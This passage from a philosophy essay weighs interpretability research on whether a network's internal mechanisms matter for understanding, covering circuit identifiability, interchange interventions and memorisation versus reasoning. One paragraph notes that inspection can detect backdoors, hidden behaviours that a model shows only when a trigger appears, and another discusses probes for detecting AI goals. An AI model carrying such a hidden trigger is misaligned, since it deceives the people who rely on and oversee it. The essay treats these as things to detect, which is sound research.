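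Kim and colleagues remark that expert human reasoners would not reason this way, but that does not matter on the evidential reply. Another small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, suppresses the repeated term at a different point in the text than GPT-2 does. Qwen2.5-1.5B was right on 90% of the arguments with false premises, compared with 70% for Llama-3.2-1B, whose mechanism is more like GPT-2's. A criterion modelled on the GPT-2 circuit would therefore have given Qwen2.5-1.5B a lower score than Llama-3.2-1B, even though it reasoned better.

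Beckmann and Queloz base part of their case that models mix recall with general methods on Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, who removed a language model's special-case components. The model, OLMo-2 7B, kept very different shares of its original accuracy on different tasks:

| Task | Share of original accuracy kept |
|---|---|
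| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Answering factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Answering factual questions with the source supplied | 93–99% |
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |

How strongly a task activated these components beforehand was a good predictor of how much its performance would drop after their removal. The separation also affected performance on new inputs in an image classifier trained with wrong labels on a tenth of its pictures. Before the removal, the classifier repeated 81.6% of the wrong labels. Afterwards it repeated 3.5% and gave the correct label for about two thirds of those pictures, and its accuracy on new pictures rose from 67.0% to 71.7%.

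The arithmetic result is harder to interpret. In one problem about sheep, the edited model wrote out the same reasoning as the original, reached 20 + 80 + 160, and gave 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues say that the model may have memorised such sums, or that exact calculation may need components that little else uses. If the second explanation is right, these specialised components could belong to a general method, and an inspector who took them as a sign of rote learning would be wrong. The inspector would have to test the model on unfamiliar sums to discover the mistake.

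### Orbits without Newton

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on the paths of planets in ten million simulated solar systems. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions. They then gave it some further training to predict the force on each planet. By Newton's law, this is proportional to the two masses multiplied together and divided by the square of the distance between them:

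*F* ∝ *m*₁*m*₂/*r*²

The researchers searched for the formula that best matched the network's predictions on each of five samples of solar systems. They got five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't include distance. For a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, the search produced Newton's law every time.

Almost perfect performance on one task was therefore a poor guide to performance on a closely related one, as the evidential reply would lead us to expect. But Vafa and colleagues discovered this without inspecting the network's internals, by giving it new tasks with a little data and observing how it extended what it had learned. When they applied a similar test to models that had learned Othello, the models that did better on the test also adapted better to new questions, such as which player has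 more pieces on the board. A critic of mechanism-based criteria could fairly say that these results came from a better behavioral test rather than from knowledge of the mechanism.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to how the network received its data. Each coordinate was one of 7,000 arbitrary symbols, so the network had to learn which places were near each other. They supplied ordinary numbers instead, and added some noise in training so that small errors wouldn't build up. Which physics the network learned then depended on how many past positions it could use. With 100, its internal state encoded the dimensions of the planet's elliptical orbit, as in Kepler's account, while with only the last two, it encoded the gravitational force almost exactly, as in Newton's.

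The Keplerian network predicted orbits more accurately than the Newtonian one because noise affected it less. Liu and colleagues still regard the Newtonian network as having the real scientific insight, and speculate that only a network of this kind could handle situations radically unlike its training. They may well be right, since fitting an ellipse doesn't help much in predicting the path of a spacecraft that fires its engines, but they did not test this. Until someone does, the evidential reply provides no grounds for crediting the Newtonian network with better physics, and anyone who credits it now is treating its structure as valuable in itself.

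### A test on olympiad problems

These experiments used small models, most of them now old. A 2026 competition uses much harder mathematics. In *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) ask entrants to forecast whether a model that has solved an olympiad problem would also solve variants of it, such as one with different numbers in the same geometrical figure. There are 180 problems, half of them never published online. Entrants may use the model's weights, its internal activity or the probabilities of its outputs, so the competition can compare forecasts based on internal evidence with forecasts based on behaviour. On the competition's website, the Fields Model Initiative asks entrants which AI "truly understands the problem", which assumes the first claim of the evidential reply.

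Štefánik and colleagues tried two simple prediction methods on one eight-billion-parameter model before the competition opened. A probe of the model's internal state was correct 58.37% of the time, and a classifier based on signs of confidence as the model wrote out its reasoning was correct 69.23% of the time. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time. The two results' margins of error overlap, but the results don't show an advantage for the probe.

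Neither method used a known mechanism, so this was not a repeat of counterfactual simulation, but it does point to a difficulty with extending that method. Researchers could propose two checks for a price range because they could see how the task divides up, but nobody has a comparable account of how a model solves an olympiad problem. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026), which favours using a model's internals to predict its behaviour on unfamiliar data, concedes that failures to generalize are still hard to detect. The organisers planned to publish their results in December 2026.

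So far, the third claim has good support for simple tasks whose mechanisms researchers can at least partly describe, but there is little evidence for or against it for the tasks people most want AI to do.

### Whether enough testing would make inspection redundant

Suppose the third claim is true in general. Critics can still object that if mechanisms are only a sign of robust ability, we could test the ability directly, and that with enough tests, examining the mechanisms would tell us nothing more.

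The usual answer is that tests are finite. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) argues that a limited set of tests cannot fully capture how a model behaves, because some behaviour appears only in circumstances nobody foresaw. This is true, but the limited number of tests is not much of a problem by itself. If a system gets 1,000 randomly chosen cases right, we can be about 95% confident that it fails on fewer than 3 in 1,000 cases of the same kind, however many of those cases there are.

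Tests are inadequate when the cases that matter differ from the test cases in a way the tester hasn't thought of, as happened with the bracket networks. The familiar strings didn't expose a counting network because none of them had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in an invalid order, and a million more familiar strings wouldn't have exposed it either. About 16% of all possible strings of twenty brackets are of this kind, so a tester who drew twenty-bracket strings at random would probably have caught a counting network within ten tries.

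Inspection can help by suggesting which inputs to test. Someone who found that a network only counted brackets would know to test it on a string with its brackets in the wrong order. Inspection can also help with failures that random tests would almost never find. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* mentions backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger.

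Inspection can also help when no one knows the right answer. Testing a system requires knowing the right answers, but people often consult a system because they don't. Once researchers have set up counterfactual simulation on familiar questions, they can use it to examine the model as it answers a new one. If the method worked for medical questions, a doctor could use it to detect that an answer had not come from the model's usual method before anyone knew whether the answer was right.

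Inspection also involves generalizing from a limited sample. The syllogism circuit behaved differently on syllogisms about pilots than on syllogisms written with letters, and a forecast is only as good as the researchers' identification of the mechanism. So defenders of the evidential reply can't claim that inspection removes the need for tests, only that it adds to the evidence from them. They can concede that inspection would be redundant if we already knew how a system would perform on every possible case. It is useful because we can't test every case, just as an engineer checks a bridge for rust because she can't drive every future lorry over it.

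### The choice that a lookup table forces

The concession leads to a harder problem with Block's lookup-table machine, whose answers we know in advance because he stipulated that all of them are sensible. No input is new to the machine, and changing irrelevant features of a question never makes it go wrong. The first claim of the evidential reply therefore implies that it understands what people say to it. Finding only a table inside can't count against this conclusion, because on this reply mechanisms matter only as evidence of ability, and the machine's ability is not in doubt.

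One way to avoid the conclusion is to require a wider ability that includes learning. Vafa and colleagues showed how to test for this by giving a system a small amount of data about a new task. A spreadsheet that lists every sum modulo 113 would fail, because entering twenty sums modulo 114 would not give it any of the others. But Block's machine would pass, because a judge could spend half an hour teaching it an invented card game and its lookup table would already contain the replies of someone gradually learning the game.

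Another way is to restrict the first claim to systems that could actually exist. The machine would be larger than the universe, so it would no longer be a counterexample. But the restricted claim describes what accompanies understanding in practice, not what understanding is, so a defender of a constitutive requirement could accept it without changing their view.

Those who want to keep it as an account of what understanding is have two options. The first is to accept that the machine understands. This keeps the account simple and rules out chauvinism towards anything that performs well. The experiments also remain as useful as before. Any table that people could build for open-ended conversation would have gaps, so discovering that a system relied on one would still be a reason to expect failures.

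The obvious problem with this option is that hardly anyone believes the perfect table understands anything. A defender might reply that all the tables we have met were short and failed on new questions, so we may distrust the perfect one out of habit. That explains some of the resistance, but many people still think the machine understands nothing even after they fully accept that it will never make a mistake. This option also changes what we should say about an examination candidate who reads from a script. If the script covered every question anyone could ask him, the examiner would have to say that the candidate and his script together understood photosynthesis.

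The second option is to add a minimal constitutive requirement: a system does not understand a subject if it merely retrieves a separate stored answer to each question about it. This excludes Block's machine and the spreadsheet, but it does not exclude a Martian, bird or network just for working differently from us. Teachers would not need to inspect anyone's internal mechanisms, because an open-ended conversation already rules out pure retrieval.

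This requirement also has drawbacks. Defenders of the evidential reply can no longer say that mechanisms are only evidence, since one fact about them has become part of what understanding is. The requirement also needs a boundary. Applying it to one subject at a time prevents someone from adding a pocket calculator to a lookup table and claiming that the whole machine now does more than retrieve. But within a subject, real systems mix retrieval with calculation, and the results from Merullo and colleagues range from recitation to logic with no obvious place to draw a line. It may be best to exclude only pure retrieval and judge every mixture by how well it handles new questions.

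Defenders also have to explain why retrieval should disqualify a system that never fails. They can't say that retrieval predicts failure, because here it doesn't. The most natural reason for them to give is that understanding is a grasp of connections, which a table of separate answers lacks. But if connections are what matter, the ability to answer new questions looks more like a result of understanding than understanding itself. Someone who takes the second option for this reason has come close to accepting a very undemanding form of the generic reading.

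The second option still seems better. It is less simple, but it avoids a conclusion that few people can accept, and what it rules out is so extreme that it carries little risk of chauvinism. No experiment could decide between the two options, because both lead to the same predictions about how any system will perform. They do disagree about the spreadsheet of sums modulo 113, which anybody could make. On the first option it understands the sums as well as the network does, and on the second it doesn't understand them at all.

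## How far inspection can establish which mechanism a network uses

Anyone who opens the spreadsheet of sums can see that it only stores answers. A trained network is harder to read, because its weights are numbers with nothing to mark which of them belong together. Using mechanisms either as a requirement for understanding or as evidence of it assumes that researchers can work out what the network is doing. They may not be able to if the mechanism isn't identifiable, meaning that more than one explanation fits the evidence equally well.

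### Listing every explanation of a tiny network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested identifiability on networks small enough for them to list possible explanations exhaustively. One network computed *exclusive or* (XOR), which takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and gives 1 if exactly one of them is 1. It had two layers of three neurons between the inputs and the output. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler operations, including these two:

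(A or B) and not (A and B)

(A and not B) or (B and not A)

One method of computing XOR checks that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs aren't both 1. Another lists the two cases in which the answer is 1. To explain a network fully, a researcher would have to identify which method it uses and which neurons carry out each step.

Researchers usually either find a circuit and then interpret it, or start with an algorithm and look for it in the network. Méloux and colleagues tried both. For the first approach, they ran each possible part of the network on its own as a candidate circuit, and 85 of these circuits got every answer right. They then read each neuron as a logic gate, but the same neuron can be read as different gates. For example, a neuron's activity might be 0 when inputs A and B are both 0, 0.5 when one of them is 1, and 1 when both are. It computes "A or B" if we count any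 activity above 0.25 as "on", but "A and B" if we count only activity above 0.75. Such choices multiply from neuron to neuron, and the 85 circuits had 45,543 consistent readings in all, an average of about 536 each.

For the second approach, they took an algorithm and looked for neurons that might hold its intermediate results. They tested each candidate group with an *interchange intervention*, as Huang and colleagues did when forecasting wrong answers, by copying the group's activity from one run into another and checking the effect on the output. Méloux and colleagues tried only two algorithms on the XOR network. Both passed perfectly, and there were 159 ways of matching them to the neurons.

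Larger networks had more explanations. Widening the layers from two neurons to five raised the median number from 38 to 910,000 with the first approach and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number, but the effect levelled off after four functions. The last few layers of a much larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s contained 3,209 working circuits.

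Preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one, and Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a different account. They also ask whether uniqueness matters. Physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which posit different entities and make the same predictions. Someone who uses mechanisms as evidence of understanding can likewise accept more than one explanation, since an explanation that correctly predicts new answers is useful even if another would do as well. That isn't enough for someone who makes a particular algorithm a condition of understanding XOR, because they need to know whether the network really uses it.

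The XOR example poses a problem even for the minimal requirement that rules out pure retrieval. The second formula is close to a lookup table, since it lists the inputs for which the answer is 1, while the first looks more like a rule. If both fit a network equally well, we can't tell by inspection whether the network retrieves or calculates. But XOR has only four possible inputs. When a task has too many cases to store, the network can't be using pure retrieval, whichever reading is right.

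### When any algorithm fits any network

Putnam argued in 1988 that every ordinary physical system can be read as running every program of a simple kind. Suppose a program passes through the states A, B, A, B. A wall also passes through a series of states, because its molecules are always moving. If we label the wall's first and third states "A" and its second and fourth "B", the wall has run the program. If running a program took no more than this kind of labelling, running the right program could not distinguish a mind from a wall. Searle made a similar argument in 1992.

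The philosopher David Chalmers replied that a system does not run a program just because its states can be labelled afterwards to match it. A program determines what would have happened if its state had been different, and a system that runs it must have parts that affect one another as the program's parts do. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) makes the related point that relabelling a wall's states does not give it independent outputs for different inputs.

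Interchange interventions seem to meet Chalmers's demand, since they test what would happen if an internal state were different. But Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that these interventions are not enough either. To perform one, a researcher translates the network's internal state into the variables of an algorithm, changes a variable, translates the result back and looks at the output. If the researcher may use any translation, however complicated, then any algorithm for a task can be matched to any network that performs it, under five conditions:

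1. The possible inputs can be put in a list, even an infinite one.
2. No layer of the network loses any information about the input.
3. Every layer has states that would lead to each possible output.
4. The network is large enough for the algorithm to fit into it.
5. The network gives the right answers.

The second condition explains much of the result. If a layer still contains all the information about the input, a complicated enough translation can compute the algorithm's intermediate result from that layer, and the researcher then attributes the translation's computation to the network.

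Sutter and colleagues found that this can happen in practice, even with models that fail the fifth condition. They used sentences in which, for example, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, so the next word should be "Juana". The algorithm uses the order of the names to pick one. With a flexible translation, it almost perfectly matched untrained language models, which had random weights and could not do the task.

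A mechanism-based criterion that allowed such translations would be far too liberal, in Block's terms, because it would exclude almost nothing. Even a network that had memorised every sum modulo 113 could count as adding by rotation if it met the five conditions.

The usual remedy is to allow only linear translations, which can rotate or stretch the space of a network's activity but cannot bend it. In the mango task, linear translations came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model, and the match improved roughly as the model learned the task. But a researcher who accepted only linear translations could miss mechanisms that store information in other ways. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) mentions small recurrent networks, trained to repeat sequences of symbols, that record a symbol's position by the size of a signal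 and its identity by the signal's direction. The remedy for liberalism therefore brings back a risk of chauvinism, and Sutter and colleagues admit that they cannot formally justify preferring linear translations.

Geiger and colleagues consider two further restrictions. Researchers could accept only "natural" ways of dividing up a network, or they could require independent grounds for saying what a state represents. They propose instead to separate implementation from explanation. They accept that a network implements any algorithm that some translation fits, but they think the algorithm explains the network's performance well only if it helps predict what the network will do in new cases.

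They illustrate this with a child who sees two pairs of pictures, one of shapes and one of faces, and has to say whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both match or neither does. If she compares the pictures within each pair and then compares the two results, she should also be able to do the task with arrows, as long as she can tell up from down. A contrived translation does not support this kind of prediction. Sutter and colleagues' flexible translation failed when they tested it on names they had not used to fit it.

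Prediction is the most attractive of these restrictions because it does not favour any format in advance. However, it suits the evidential reading better than the constitutive one, because it does not distinguish between two algorithms that predict every new answer equally well.

### Different circuits that do the same thing

Larger models have the same problem. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves, under mild assumptions, that several circuits with little overlap can reproduce the same behaviour of a language model. A large model has so many connections that different selections of them can add up to almost the same result. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that alternative groups of neurons are common when a model is unsure of its answer and less so when it is confident.

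But different circuits need not be different mechanisms. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied five language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to continue a repeated sequence of words. If A B C D is followed by some other words and then A B C again, the correct next word is D. The researchers used words from four frequency bands, from rare to very common, and a mixed set. They ran an automatic circuit search three times for each combination of model and word set, which gave 75 circuits.

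In the largest model, circuits for different word-frequency bands shared an average of only 37% of the connections found in either one. But circuits from repeated searches within the same band shared only 39%, so most of the difference came from the search rather than from the model using different mechanisms to copy rare and common words.

Bayat Makou and colleagues then tested how the differences between circuits affected performance. Connections that appeared in the circuits for only one band produced 81% to 97% as much improvement on the other bands as on their own. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The researchers could also swap internal activity between bands without disrupting the copying.

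This result would mean little if the tests could never detect a real difference, so the researchers also trained small networks to follow one of two rules, depending on a cue. The network had to either copy a word from the prompt or ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised list. The tests found the difference in six networks where direct interventions had confirmed that the two rules used different components, which is encouraging for distinguishing retrieval from other ways of answering. The study of rare and common words could still have missed very small effects, and it did not look for differences between word positions or inside individual components.

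### What a certificate establishes

In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) ask which claims about a mechanism can be settled with a limited number of experiments. They trained 30 recurrent networks, which read their input one step at a time, to determine whether it contained an odd or even number of 1s. This task is equivalent to applying XOR repeatedly. All 30 networks got every answer right.

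Each network had six internal units. To find out how many of them carried the running result, the researchers used interchange interventions, copying the activity of a set of units from a run on one string into a run on another. If those units carried the result, the final answer should follow the string the activity came from. The smallest set that succeeded more than 90% of the time had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

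All these networks track whether the count is odd or even, so their differences seem to be more in wiring than in algorithm. Such differences would be a poor basis for a criterion of understanding. In one language model that He and colleagues followed through training, the number of components needed to pass a 95% threshold on another task went from two to three and back to two, while the model's accuracy hardly changed.

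He and colleagues also worked out how much evidence a claim needs. Their certificate is a rule for deciding when to stop experimenting and assert the claim, with at most a chosen risk of being wrong, whatever the network's true mechanism. If that risk is *α*, the average number of interventions needed is at least

log(1/*α*) ÷ *D*\*

Here *D*\* is the average information each intervention provides for distinguishing the network from the most similar one for which the claim is false. With a 5% risk, log(1/*α*) is about 3, so if *D*\* is 0.01, the researchers need at least 300 interventions.

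If *D*\* is zero, no amount of data will help. He and colleagues describe two noisy networks, one with feedback loops and one without, whose outputs have the same probabilities for every input at a given delay, so nobody could tell them apart by testing inputs and outputs at that delay. Recording one unit inside the network, however, gave odds of about 20:1 after 17 trials.

The researchers then tried certificates on seven language models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters. A typical claim was that some set of at most three attention heads, the components that move information between words, carried the answer more than 90% of the time. For each claim, they first predicted how many interventions certification would take, then replaced the heads' activity at the last word with activity from another prompt. They certified 220 of 223 claims, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions each.

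A certificate protects against being misled by a lucky sample. In a related test on smaller models, judging the claim directly from success rates estimated on 100 prompts led to the wrong conclusion 38% of the time when the claim was false by half a percentage point. Each certificate still carries a 5% risk of error, but every set of heads the researchers certified also passed a separate check on new prompts.

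A certified set proves that at least one small set of heads is enough to carry the answer, but other heads might be able to carry it too. To find the minimum size, the researchers had to rule out every smaller set, which took about 1,000 interventions for all the single heads in a model and between 100,000 and 300,000 for all the pairs. They established the exact minimum in six of the 16 combinations of model and task. Recalling a country's capital, for example, took two heads in a model with 1.5 billion parameters and three in both a smaller and a larger model from the same family.

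Even the exact number is not enough to tell how the model got the answer. Heads that pass on "Paris" at the last word may be passing on a stored fact or the result of earlier reasoning. The certificates also cover only prompts like those the researchers used. A certificate can establish that one circuit works without establishing what it computes or that it is the only circuit, so the certificates are consistent with the finding that many explanations fit one network. The three remaining claims may still be true, but He and colleagues did not gather enough evidence to assert them.

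### When nobody finds the expected structure

The chauvinism objection usually concerns what understanding is, but multiple realizability also creates a problem about evidence:

1. Researchers look for structures that they have already seen or can describe.
2. A system may understand something by means of a structure unlike any of these.
3. So a search for the known structures can fail even when the system understands.

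*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) raises this problem for researchers who use probes to detect whether an AI system is pursuing a goal. These researchers train a probe on the internal states of systems they take to have goals, and hope it will detect goals in other systems. But two systems that both pursue cheese, for example, may do so by radically different means, so a probe trained on one may be useless for the other.

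To test this, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two classification tasks. They then trained probes to identify a network's task from its weights, but the probes did no better than guessing. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goals have no unique signature in the weights, which is a broad conclusion to draw from one experiment. Sorting data points is hardly a goal in the sense that finding cheese is, and they acknowledge that the probes may be at fault. A probe trained on the networks' activity instead of their weights might have succeeded. The probes' failure also gives no reason to doubt that the networks had been trained differently.

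In discussing attempts to measure goals from behaviour, Rajcic and Søgaard write that "absence of measurement isn't evidence of absence". That is too strong if it means that a failed search never counts. How much it counts depends on how often the search would succeed if there were something to find. The odds calculation for test results applies here too, again with invented numbers. Suppose that a system is as likely to understand a subject as not, and that researchers search it for a structure:

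| Type of search | Chance of a find if it understands | Chance of a find if it doesn't | Odds of understanding after a find | Odds of understanding after no find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For one familiar structure | 0.4 | 0.05 | 8:1 | 1:1.6 |
| For nearly every structure that would work | 0.95 | 0.05 | 19:1 | 1:19 |
| With a translation that fits any network | 1 | 1 | 1:1 | Never happens |

In the first row, only 40% of the systems that understand the subject use the familiar structure in a form the search can detect. Finding it raises our confidence from 50% to 89%, but failing to find it lowers it only to 39%. In the second row, failing to find the structure is strong evidence against understanding, because the search would miss very few systems that understand. The third row shows the problem that Sutter and colleagues identified, where even finding the structure is no evidence of understanding.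 Positive findings are therefore stronger evidence than negative ones only when the search is selective enough to fail on systems that lack the structure.

Doctors already treat brain scans in roughly this way, and do not let a missing response on a scan outweigh a patient's ability to follow commands. A component's role in a network can also be hard to detect. If researchers disable an important attention head, other heads may take over its work, which Bayat Makou and colleagues mention as the Hydra effect. An unchanged answer is therefore weak evidence that the disabled head was doing nothing.

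Researchers can strengthen a negative finding by first checking that their method detects the structure in a system known to have it, as Bayat Makou and colleagues did with the networks that followed two rules. They can also search a complete list of candidates, as He and colleagues did with pairs of heads. But nobody has a complete list of the structures that could produce an understanding of fractions, let alone of a friend's grief.

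It is often better to look for evidence of a different mechanism than to infer a lack of understanding merely from failing to find an expected structure. If researchers change one stored entry in a system, and this changes one answer but none of the related answers, they have direct evidence of retrieval. They would still have to check that the system does not use a better method on other questions.

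This affects which constitutive requirements anyone could apply. If understanding requires a particular structure, an inspector can show that a system doesn't understand only by showing that it lacks that structure, which multiple realizability makes hard whenever the structure could take unfamiliar forms. If the requirement is only that the system does more than retrieve stored answers, the inspector has to show that retrieval accounts for all of its answers.
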